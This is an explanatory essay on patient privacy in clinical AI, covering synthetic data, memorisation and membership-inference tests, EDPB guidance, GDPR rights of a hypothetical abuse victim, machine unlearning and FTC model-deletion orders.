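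Differential privacy conflicts with data minimisation. *SoK* notes that a differentially private model needs more records to reach the same accuracy. By copying more patients' notes into the training set, a hospital could therefore better protect each patient from people who use the model, without losing accuracy. The usual form of differential privacy doesn't protect the copied notes themselves, because the hospital collects the real notes first and adds noise during training. Another form adds noise before the data leave the person, but it typically makes models much worse.

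The hospital should decide which danger is greater. If strangers will be able to query the model, differential privacy is probably worth some loss of accuracy. If the model will never leave a restricted system, a smaller training set may protect patients more. Removing irrelevant fields helps in both cases, because it also makes differentially private training work better.

### Synthetic records

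Developers usually make synthetic data by training a generator on real records and then having it produce new ones. A simple generator might count how often each injury occurs at each age and produce fictional patients in the same proportions. Modern generators use neural networks, which can imitate much more complicated patterns.

A generator of synthetic records is itself trained on real ones, so a hospital must have a lawful purpose for training it, just as it would for training a classifier. Once it is trained, contractors can label invented notes without reading about a real person's assault, and outside developers can test software without seeing a patient's file.

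The invented records may still reveal something about real people. If the hospital has treated only one 83-year-old for strangulation, even the simple generator might produce an 83-year-old with strangulation injuries. A neural network can memorise much longer passages. *SoK* notes that this gets worse with small training sets, so synthetic data may offer the least protection where real data are scarcest. It adds that synthetic data have no formal privacy guarantee unless developers train the generator with differential privacy.

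In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso found that synthetic data either failed to prevent attackers from inferring things about people in the original data or lost much of its usefulness. It offered no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods of anonymisation, and the trade-off was harder to predict. When a hospital deletes a field from its records, it knows what it has removed, but it can't easily tell which details synthetic data will preserve.

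Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, are more optimistic and conclude that such models do preserve privacy. They used measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and glucose from two intensive-care databases. Both findings could be right, because privacy depends on the records, the generator and the attack. But blood-pressure readings reveal much less than free text, so anyone applying the optimistic result to counselling notes should first repeat the attacks on those notes.

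A related method compresses a dataset into a small set of artificial examples. In *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 such examples for each outcome scored 0.891 at one hospital site, compared with 0.911 for a model trained on all the data. This method could let other developers train models without handling the original records. But the compression relied on models trained on the full data, so the result doesn't show that the hospital could have used fewer patients' records.

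### Invented therapy sessions

Some generators don't need clinical records. For *Thousand Voices of Trauma*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2025) used a general language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to write 3,000 synthetic conversations from prolonged exposure therapy. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients repeatedly describe the traumatic memory until it becomes less distressing. A program generated 500 fictional clients, each with an age, a background and a type of trauma, and the model wrote six conversations for each client, covering different parts of a session. The team used no real transcripts, but psychotherapists drew on their experience of giving the therapy to help refine the model's instructions.

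This is about as close as anyone has come to training a model without real trauma records, although the language model had learned from text by real people, some of whom had probably written about their own traumas.

Seven therapists evaluated two of the 3,000 transcripts. They thought the clients' accounts were detailed and the clients at least moderately engaged. They were less impressed with the therapist in the transcripts, who repeatedly told clients to take a deep breath. Three rated the sessions "not appropriate" and four "somewhat appropriate". This is a very small sample, but the ratings hardly support using the dataset to train a chatbot for patients.

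The paper also calls the distribution of traumas and symptoms realistic, which is doubtful. The program gave each client one to three symptoms or behaviours from a list of ten. If it chose at random, each would appear in about 20% of clients, and the actual figures range from 16.6% for dissociation to 23.4% for nightmares. A model trained on these clients would learn how the program assigned symptoms rather than how common they are among traumatised people.

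Much of the same team then compared 200 synthetic therapy sessions with 200 real ones in *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025). Turn-taking was almost identical, but the average turn was 69 words long in real sessions and 23 in synthetic ones. Real turns also varied much more in length, and real patients sometimes talk for minutes on end.

The clinicians worried about subtler mistakes. Therapists are supposed to ask patients to rate their distress about every five minutes, and the synthetic therapists sometimes did this incorrectly. One praised a patient's "really powerful insight" in the middle of the exercise, which pulls the patient out of the memory she is supposed to stay with. Because the praise sounds kind, someone without clinical training would probably consider it good therapy, and a model trained on it might learn to copy it.

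The paper's claim that synthetic sessions reproduce the core of the therapy is much weaker than it looks. The statistical test looks for differences between real and synthetic sessions, so a very low p-value is evidence that they differ. Yet the paper treats very low p-values on measures such as emotional engagement and the handling of avoidance as signs of "strong alignment", when they suggest that the synthetic sessions were unlike the real ones. On three other measures, including how distress changed over the session, the test found no clear difference, which the paper describes as a weakness.

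Invented sessions could still be useful for teaching students to spot a therapist's mistakes, as the team suggests, or for checking that software runs before it reaches patients. Another option is to use real sessions from patients who have agreed to take part in research, as the comparison did. A few hundred of these may be more useful than thousands of invented ones to a developer who wants to know how people actually talk about trauma.

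### Does synthetic data get around consent?

*Thousand Voices of Trauma* presents it as an advantage that synthetic data "can circumvent typical ethical and legal barriers". Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, see this circumvention as one of the two main risks of synthetic data. The other is "diversity-washing", in which a developer adds invented people from a minority to a dataset and then claims to have represented that minority.

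Their argument about consent draws on the FTC's actions against American companies that trained models on deceptively collected data. Such cases depend on tracing a model back to the people whose data was used to train it. If a company trains a generator on those people's data and then trains its product only on the generator's output, the connection is much harder to prove, and the company can truthfully say that its product was never trained on a real record.

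Suppose Ruth objects to her counselling notes being used for a chatbot, but the charity trains a generator on them anyway and sells the invented notes it produces to a company. The charity has to justify this use of her notes even if the invented ones are anonymous, just as it would have to justify removing her name from the originals. "Creating synthetic data" is as vague a purpose as "machine learning", so the charity should state what the invented notes are for and apply the compatibility test to that purpose.

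The charge is much weaker against the therapy dataset itself, because its creators didn't process any patient's transcript. The barriers they avoided exist to protect patients, and no patient's confidence was at stake. Whitney and Norman's other worry still applies, though, because the dataset looks more inclusive than it is. Its clients are spread almost evenly across eight world regions, but a Somali refugee among them is a character generated by a language model, so a developer who wants to know whether a tool works for refugees has to ask real ones.

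### Creating illegal images by accident

Demand for synthetic data is growing among companies that detect online abuse. In DSIT's review, they said that good real data are expensive, that platforms won't share theirs and that police databases are mostly closed to outside companies. Several also complained that synthetic images can be "too perfect". Real images are often blurred, badly lit or cluttered, and a classifier trained on clean ones may fail on them.

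Their main ethical concern was that an image generator might produce CSAM by mistake. This could happen to a company that only wants harmless pictures of children in swimwear, because the generator may misinterpret a request or combine things it learned separately. In Britain the company would then face the same legal risk as someone who tests a generator's safeguards.

SafeToNet, a British company, generates only neutral images. It adds the poor lighting and blur that real cameras produce, and it has safeguards to keep the generator from making anything illegal. The images help its software avoid flagging innocent content. Like the donated childhood photographs, though, they teach the model only what abuse doesn't look like.

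Generating abuse images to train a detector would fill that gap, but it would be a bad idea even if the law allowed it. A generator that can make realistic abuse images is dangerous if anyone copies it, and its ability to do so may come from training on pictures of real victims. Eyes-off training on images that the police already hold is safer and would probably produce a better classifier.

### Real records for testing

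However developers train a model, they need real cases to test whether it works. A classifier trained on invented notes might perform well on other invented notes but miss half the women it should identify among real patients.

Testing requires far fewer records than training. Suppose the hospital expects its classifier to miss about 10% of victims and wants to measure that rate to within three percentage points. It needs roughly 400 confirmed cases, plus some notes about other injuries, compared with the 23,000 notes in the earlier example. The hospital could realistically ask 400 people for permission, through someone other than the doctor who treats them.

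The people who agree may be easier to recognise than the people who refuse, so the hospital might overestimate how well the classifier works. It could compare the two groups on a few basic facts, such as age and type of injury, if the law allows it to use those facts without consent. Checking the classifier for a small minority is harder, because the test needs a few hundred cases from each minority and a single hospital may see only a dozen a year. Several hospitals could run the same test on their own records and share only the numbers of victims found and missed, if those numbers are large enough not to identify anyone.

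## What remains in a trained model, and what can a victim demand?

A trained model usually keeps little that anyone could trace to one patient, but some models reproduce names, dates and whole passages from their training records. Victims have legal rights to find out how organisations used their records, to stop the use and to claim compensation. These rights work fairly well against a training set but much less well against a finished model, because nobody can find one patient's record in the model and delete it.

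### Testing for memorisation

The extraction test is one of two main tests researchers use. They give the model the beginning of a training record and check whether it produces the rest. If Ruth's partner typed "fractured left wrist, patient states that" into a model that had memorised her note, it might finish the sentence with what she told the doctor.

This works only on models that generate text or predict events. A model that labels text can't reproduce a passage because, as *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains, it can answer only with one of its labels. The hospital's violence classifier has the same limitation. Researchers would instead test it with membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they have already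 seen. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. He trains several imitation models on parts of a dataset he controls.
2. He compares their confidence about records they trained on with their confidence about other records.
3. He trains a program to tell the two patterns apart.
4. He runs a copy of Ruth's record through the hospital's model, and the program judges from the model's confidence whether the hospital trained on it.

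If the hospital trained a model on notes from women who had disclosed violence, and Ruth's partner found out that her note was in the training set, he would learn that she had told someone. To find this out, he would need a copy of her record or something close to it, which most attackers don't have.

### What researchers have found in clinical models

The most worrying results come from free text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a language model to diagnose patients using 10,000 inpatient records from a Yale hospital system. They left the identifiers in to see what the model would retain. When they gave it 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a record, it reproduced a run of at least 30 more in about 2% of cases. With 500 tokens, it did so in 28% of cases. Before this training the figure was 7%, presumably because hospital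 notes share many stock phrases.

The model reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 901 names, across 10,000 outputs. Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the original notes and found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance abuse and family traumas. Removing identifiers before training would have prevented much of this, but the detection software missed 30 identifiers in those 200 outputs, and the 98 other details are not standard identifiers.

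Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem either, because memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh.

Models trained on coded events seem to retain less. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model much like England's Foresight on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a collection of American hospital records that researchers can use. They ran three tests:

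- They gave the model up to 400 events and codes from a patient's history and asked for the next 100. It did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on patients it had trained on than on others.
- They gave it just enough of a history to single out one patient with depression, without mentioning the depression. The best version produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for patients it had trained on and 16.8% for others.
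- They trained a second model on the same histories, each ending in a random label, A or B. Because the label has nothing to do with anyone's health, the model can know it only by memorising it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.549 for its training patients and 0.5 for others.

Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained a third model on only 1,000 patients, and it scored a perfect 1 on the label test. This shows that the test can detect strong memorisation, and that the larger model had very little of it. The depression test is less reassuring for victims of violence. Depression was chosen partly because it was common, affecting about 12% of patients, so we can infer little from the result about a diagnosis that appears three times in the data.

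Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested another model trained on MIMIC-IV. Given patients' ages and other basic facts, the model revealed nothing sensitive. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it repeatedly predicted a mental health diagnosis for 202 patients and was correct for 72% of them. Much of this is probably the ordinary medical inference the model is meant to perform. Membership inference did not work significantly better than chance. Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, found "limited but measurable" leakage from a model that answers questions about patients.

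In an example that is harder to explain, Tonekaboni and colleagues gave the model a description of a 48-year-old with a history of falls whom the emergency department had soon discharged, and it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. They test whether such a prediction comes from memorized data by changing the patient's age slightly and running the model again. If the prediction disappears, it probably came from a particular person's record.

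A model's wrong guess can also do damage, because an abusive partner or an insurer might mistake it for a leaked record. Stibbe and colleagues' model predicted depression in 11% of its attempts for patients in its training data whose records never mentioned the condition.

### Why victims' records are more exposed

A model can learn about broken wrists from thousands of patients without retaining much about any of them. But if a note describes a combination of injuries and events that appears nowhere else, the model can predict its wording well only by retaining something about that note. Details retained from such a note are also easier to recognise. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of a record with no names that mentions an accident "widely reported in the press".

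The experimental evidence on rare clinical records is thin. When Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data, they found two worrying cases, but in both the diagnosis in the prompt strongly implied the sensitive condition. The model also produced rare codes less often than they occurred in real records. A leak would probably hurt patients with rare diagnoses more than others, but it is less clear that the model leaks their records more often.

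Repetition adds to the risk. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a slightly altered copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Software that removes duplicates leaves these altered copies in place. If Ruth's account of the assault reappears with small changes in five later letters and notes, they could count for as much as four exact copies, a risk that patients with one uneventful visit don't face.

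Small training sets also make memorisation more likely, so data minimisation can conflict with preventing it. Cutting the hospital's training set from 200,000 notes to 20,000 protects the 180,000 patients it leaves out, but may expose the others more. The hospital should still cut the set if it can, then repeat the memorisation tests on the model trained on the smaller set. It should also plant random labels before training, because the most informative test requires them.

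### When is a model anonymous?

These tests have legal consequences because data protection law doesn't apply to an anonymous model. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's regulator had requested, rejects this as a general rule, so regulators have to assess each model separately.

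The EDPB treats a model as anonymous if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. This assessment considers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The likelihood must be insignificant for every data subject, so a low average risk is not enough if the model outputs the record of one woman's rape examination. A model designed to reproduce information about its training subjects, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

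Regulators may require less testing for a model that only hospital staff can use than for one that anybody can download. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the kind of attack tested. The controller must document its tests and safeguards. If a regulator can't confirm from those documents that the model is anonymous, it may find that the controller has breached its duty of accountability.

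The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, follows *EDPS v SRB* in assessing anonymity separately for each holder. It lists partners, friends and neighbours among those who may know enough to identify someone, and warns controllers against assuming that nobody is motivated to try. Under the draft, a contract that forbids identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical measures. If anonymisation fails for some people in a dataset, the controller must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles those people's records separately.

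The attention to partners would help Ruth considerably. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The digidata newsletter *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the attention to context but finds the framework too burdensome.

Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it does not store the pictures it was trained on. Neither judgment decides what counts as personal data, but a victim whose words a model can reproduce would cite the Munich one.

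### When can legitimate interests support training?

Opinion 28/2024 next explains how a company can rely on legitimate interests. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, such as developing a chatbot or detecting fraud, and the company must have no less intrusive way to pursue it. In the balancing test, regulators consider what people could reasonably expect. A line about AI in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean anyone expected the training. If the balance is against the company, it can add safeguards beyond those the law requires. For example, it could wait before using the data to give people time to object, let anyone opt out without giving reasons, or accept deletion requests that it could lawfully refuse. For scraped data, the EDPB suggests leaving out publications that could expose people to abuse or physical harm. A judgment that describes Ruth's assault would be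 an obvious one to leave out.

The opinion doesn't analyse Article 9 or the compatibility test, which raise the two hardest questions about Ruth's emergency note. It does cite a Court of Justice ruling that a dataset containing even one sensitive item falls under the Article 9 prohibition if the controller collected the items together and could not separate them.

The EDPB's 2026 draft on web scraping softens this prohibition for accidental collection. According to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, the draft borrows a rule for search engines, under which the prohibition binds a controller only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The developer must still filter the data, delete sensitive items it finds and monitor the model's output. Like the exception proposed in the Digital Omnibus, this rule wouldn't help a hospital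 that deliberately selects notes about violence.

### What if the training was unlawful?

A regulator that finds unlawful training can fine the developer, restrict the processing or order it to delete the unlawful records. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order the deletion of the whole training set or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, so regulators should consider whether retraining would solve the problem. For later use of the model, the EDPB distinguishes three situations:

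| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and its developer uses it | Depends on the case; the unlawful training counts against the developer when it relies on legitimate interests |
| The model retains personal data and another organisation uses it | That organisation must check how the developer got the data, and can't ignore a regulator's or court's finding |
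| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful |

Under the last row, a developer seems to benefit from breaking the law if it then anonymises the result. Suppose a company trains a violence classifier on stolen counselling notes and shows that nobody can recover anything from it. A hospital could then use the classifier, and the training would not make that use unlawful under the GDPR. A regulator could still punish the company for the training, and even order it to delete the model, but only if the regulator found out and acted. If the notes were Ruth's, she would reasonably object to the company profiting from them, even if nobody could recover her words.

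Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of EDRi told Euronews (2024) that the opinion gives national authorities broad discretion, which could lead to inconsistent enforcement. Case-by-case assessment is hard to avoid when models differ so much, but the EDPB could reduce the inconsistency by publishing worked examples with test results.

### What Ruth can ask for

Suppose Ruth suspects that the hospital used her emergency note for training. Under the GDPR she has these rights:

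| Right | What she can demand | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Whether the hospital holds or uses her data, for what purposes, and a copy | National law may restrict it for research |
| Objection (Article 21) | That the hospital stop using her note | Applies to public-task and legitimate-interest processing; the hospital may show compelling grounds, or that a public-interest task requires the research |
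| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion if the use was unlawful, the hospital no longer needs the data, or her objection succeeds | Does not apply if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it |
| Compensation (Article 82) | Money for harm that an infringement caused | She has to prove the harm |

The victim should request access first, because she can't challenge a use she doesn't know about. The hospital normally has a month to answer. She should ask specifically whether it used her records to train or test software, and which companies received them. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against Austria's postal service, that people are generally entitled to the names of the actual recipients. If the training set identifies patients only by code, the hospital may reply that it can't find her in it, but that is a poor answer if it has kept the key linking codes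 to patients.

National research exceptions to the rights of access and objection apply only where exercising the right would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one note from 23,000 before training will hardly ever do that. After the researchers have published, they have a better case for keeping the data so others can check their results, but they could still leave the victim's note out of the next model.

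Her police statement comes under the Law Enforcement Directive, which gives her no right to object. She can demand its deletion if the processing was unlawful, but the police may restrict its use instead if they must keep it as evidence. If they refuse her access, she can ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf.

Compensation is available for distress as well as financial loss. In another 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that an infringement without harm is not enough. In a 2024 case about scraped Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control of data can itself be harm, and suggested about €100 in compensation. Compensation for losing control of an account of strangulation should be higher, but perhaps not enough to pay a lawyer.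 A complaint to the regulator is free and can lead to an order that protects everyone in the dataset.

All of this depends on Ruth finding out. A hospital that plans a new use for records it collected from patients must tell those patients beforehand. An organisation that obtained the data elsewhere can skip individual notices if sending them would take disproportionate effort. British law now makes a similar exception for organisations that reuse their own records for research. Controllers that use scraped data must still publish detailed notices, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, but few victims will read the websites of companies they have never heard of.

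Even people who request erasure may not get it. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026) reports that a 2025 EDPB review of how organisations handle these requests found weak procedures and difficulties with backups and anonymisation. Hospitals could help by keeping a public list of their training projects and recording in each patient's file which projects used it, in a part of the file an abusive partner wouldn't see.

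### Can a model forget?

The reliable way to remove Ruth's note from a model is to delete it from the training set and retrain from scratch. Retraining is too expensive for the largest language models, but hospital models are much smaller. Stibbe and colleagues allowed four days to train theirs on data from 228,508 patients. A hospital that updates its model every few months could leave out everyone who has objected since the last version.

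Developers can reduce the retraining each withdrawal requires by splitting the records in advance into, say, 20 groups, training a separate model on each and combining the answers. If Ruth withdraws, they retrain only the model that used her note, which is about 5% of the work. This helps less as requests accumulate, because 20 random withdrawals would affect about 13 of the 20 groups. Each model is also trained on fewer examples of rare injuries, so this method may make the classifier worst for the patients who most need it.

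Machine unlearning also includes methods that change a finished model without retraining it from scratch. A common one adjusts the model to do worse on Ruth's note, the reverse of ordinary training, while still training it normally on other notes so that it doesn't get worse at everything.

The evidence that unlearning methods work is poor. In *TOFU* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues taught models about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove what the models had learned about some of them. None of the standard methods they tested made a model behave as if it had never learned about those authors. In *MUSE* (2024), Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods. Most reduced the model's repetition of text to some degree, but only one avoided severe leaks about which texts had been removed. For example, if a model predicts the text of a victim's record unusually badly, that can reveal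 that the record was once in its training data.

Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that compressing a model could bring back information it was supposed to have unlearned. Models that had been made to unlearn certain material while staying useful retained about 21% of it on average, and 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing their values less precisely. People routinely compress models this way to run them on cheaper computers. These experiments used general language models, and small clinical ones may behave differently, but a hospital shouldn't tell patients that unlearning has removed their records without testing the version it runs.

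Further training on other material doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues found that a model kept up to 87% of the passages it had memorised from its earlier medical training after developers adapted it to new tasks. Filters can block names in a model's output, but anyone with a copy of the model can remove the filters.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting, in its draft on web scraping, that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something, but criticizes the draft for not always adjusting its requirements to reflect this. That criticism is fair when applied to any duty to remove one record from a huge model on request. The difficulty of unlearning is also a good reason to require developers to settle objections before training, while deletion still works.

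### American orders to delete models

The FTC has gone further than ordering companies to delete data:

- Everalbum had misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC made it delete those photographs, and also the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.
- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected data from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. In 2022 they agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy both the data and any algorithms built from them.
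- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. In 2023 it accepted a five-year ban on such systems and had to delete the images and any models it had developed from them.

Deleting the model takes away what the company gained, which a fine may not do. It also avoids the argument over memorisation, because the FTC doesn't have to show that the model still contains anybody's data. But all three companies settled, so no court tested how far the remedy can go. The orders did nothing for people whose data had already spread elsewhere, and they depended on breaches of consumer or children's privacy law. An American hospital that follows the de-identification rules usually hasn't broken any promise that the FTC could enforce.

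European regulators can also order deletion, but they don't appear to have published such an order for a model trained on victims' records. The decision would be difficult for a working classifier that finds abused children, because deleting it over some unlawful training images could leave children in danger. A better order would give the developer a deadline to retrain without those images and allow only protective use until then. A chatbot company has no comparable reason to keep a model built on stolen therapy notes.

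### Should the purpose stay with the model?

The remedies so far protect people whose records a developer used. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier are more concerned about the people on whom others later use the model.

In Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, psychiatric patients let a university hospital record their voices for research into better diagnosis. The researchers anonymise the recordings and train a model that detects signs of depression in speech. They then sell the model to an insurance company, which uses it to assess people who phone about a policy. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. The GDPR does apply when the insurer analyses a caller, but the caller may have to consent or go without insurance. The hospital could also share the anonymised recordings and let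 the insurer train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier treat UK Biobank, a health research database that shared anonymised data with insurers, as a warning that this can happen.

They propose two rules. The first would require anyone who trains, uses or transfers a model to keep to the purposes for which the training data were collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, to be able to prove what those purposes were and to keep to them. If the insurer bought the voice model, it could use it only for "psychiatric research and treatment", and the same limit would apply to any larger system that contained the model. Developers whose models could be dangerous if others used them would have to register with a supervisory authority.

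This rule would close a gap. If an insurer obtained the hospital's triage tool, removing every trace of Ruth from it would not help the applicants the insurer scored with it. The rule would also honour what patients were told, which could make them more willing to contribute to research.

The rule would be difficult to enforce because an insurer's callers can't tell which models are analysing their voices. The insurer could also use the hospital's model to label thousands of recordings and train a new model on the labels. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would prohibit this indirect reuse, but a regulator would need the company's internal records to prove it had happened. Registration would at least give the regulator a starting point, and large insurers have compliance departments, as well as former employees who might disclose misuse. The rule would probably restrain established companies quite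 well but have hardly any effect on small, dishonest ones.

Open-weight release, in which a developer lets anyone download the model, is a harder problem. A licence can state a permitted purpose, but the developer doesn't know who has the file and can't get it back. A strict version of the rule would keep many models trained on sensitive records from being released openly. That seems right for a model trained on counselling notes, even without this proposal, because outsiders could keep trying to extract the notes indefinitely. But if the model detects fractures in X-rays, the main effect might be to stop poorer hospitals from using it.

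Useful reuse would suffer too if regulators read "purpose" narrowly. Doctors collected the MIMIC-IV records to treat patients, and Stibbe et al. and Tonekaboni et al. used them to study privacy. Under the strict definition, they would need to show that such research was among the original purposes. Elsewhere in their paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would allow datasets to be reused for "compatible purposes", which is more sensible but would bring back the compatibility test they criticise for letting controllers assess themselves. An independent body could decide the doubtful cases, as health data access bodies will under the European Health Data Space.

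Legislators could instead ban particular uses, such as predicting illness from an insurance applicant's voice, whatever data the model was trained on. This would be easier to enforce and would also apply to an insurer that trained a similar model on its own customers' calls, which a purpose limit might allow. But a list of bans covers only the harms legislators have thought of, and it doesn't hold the hospital to what it told its patients. For records like Ruth's, there is a good case for combining a ban on using any model to penalise people for having been victims with a purpose limit on models trained on what victims disclosed to get help.
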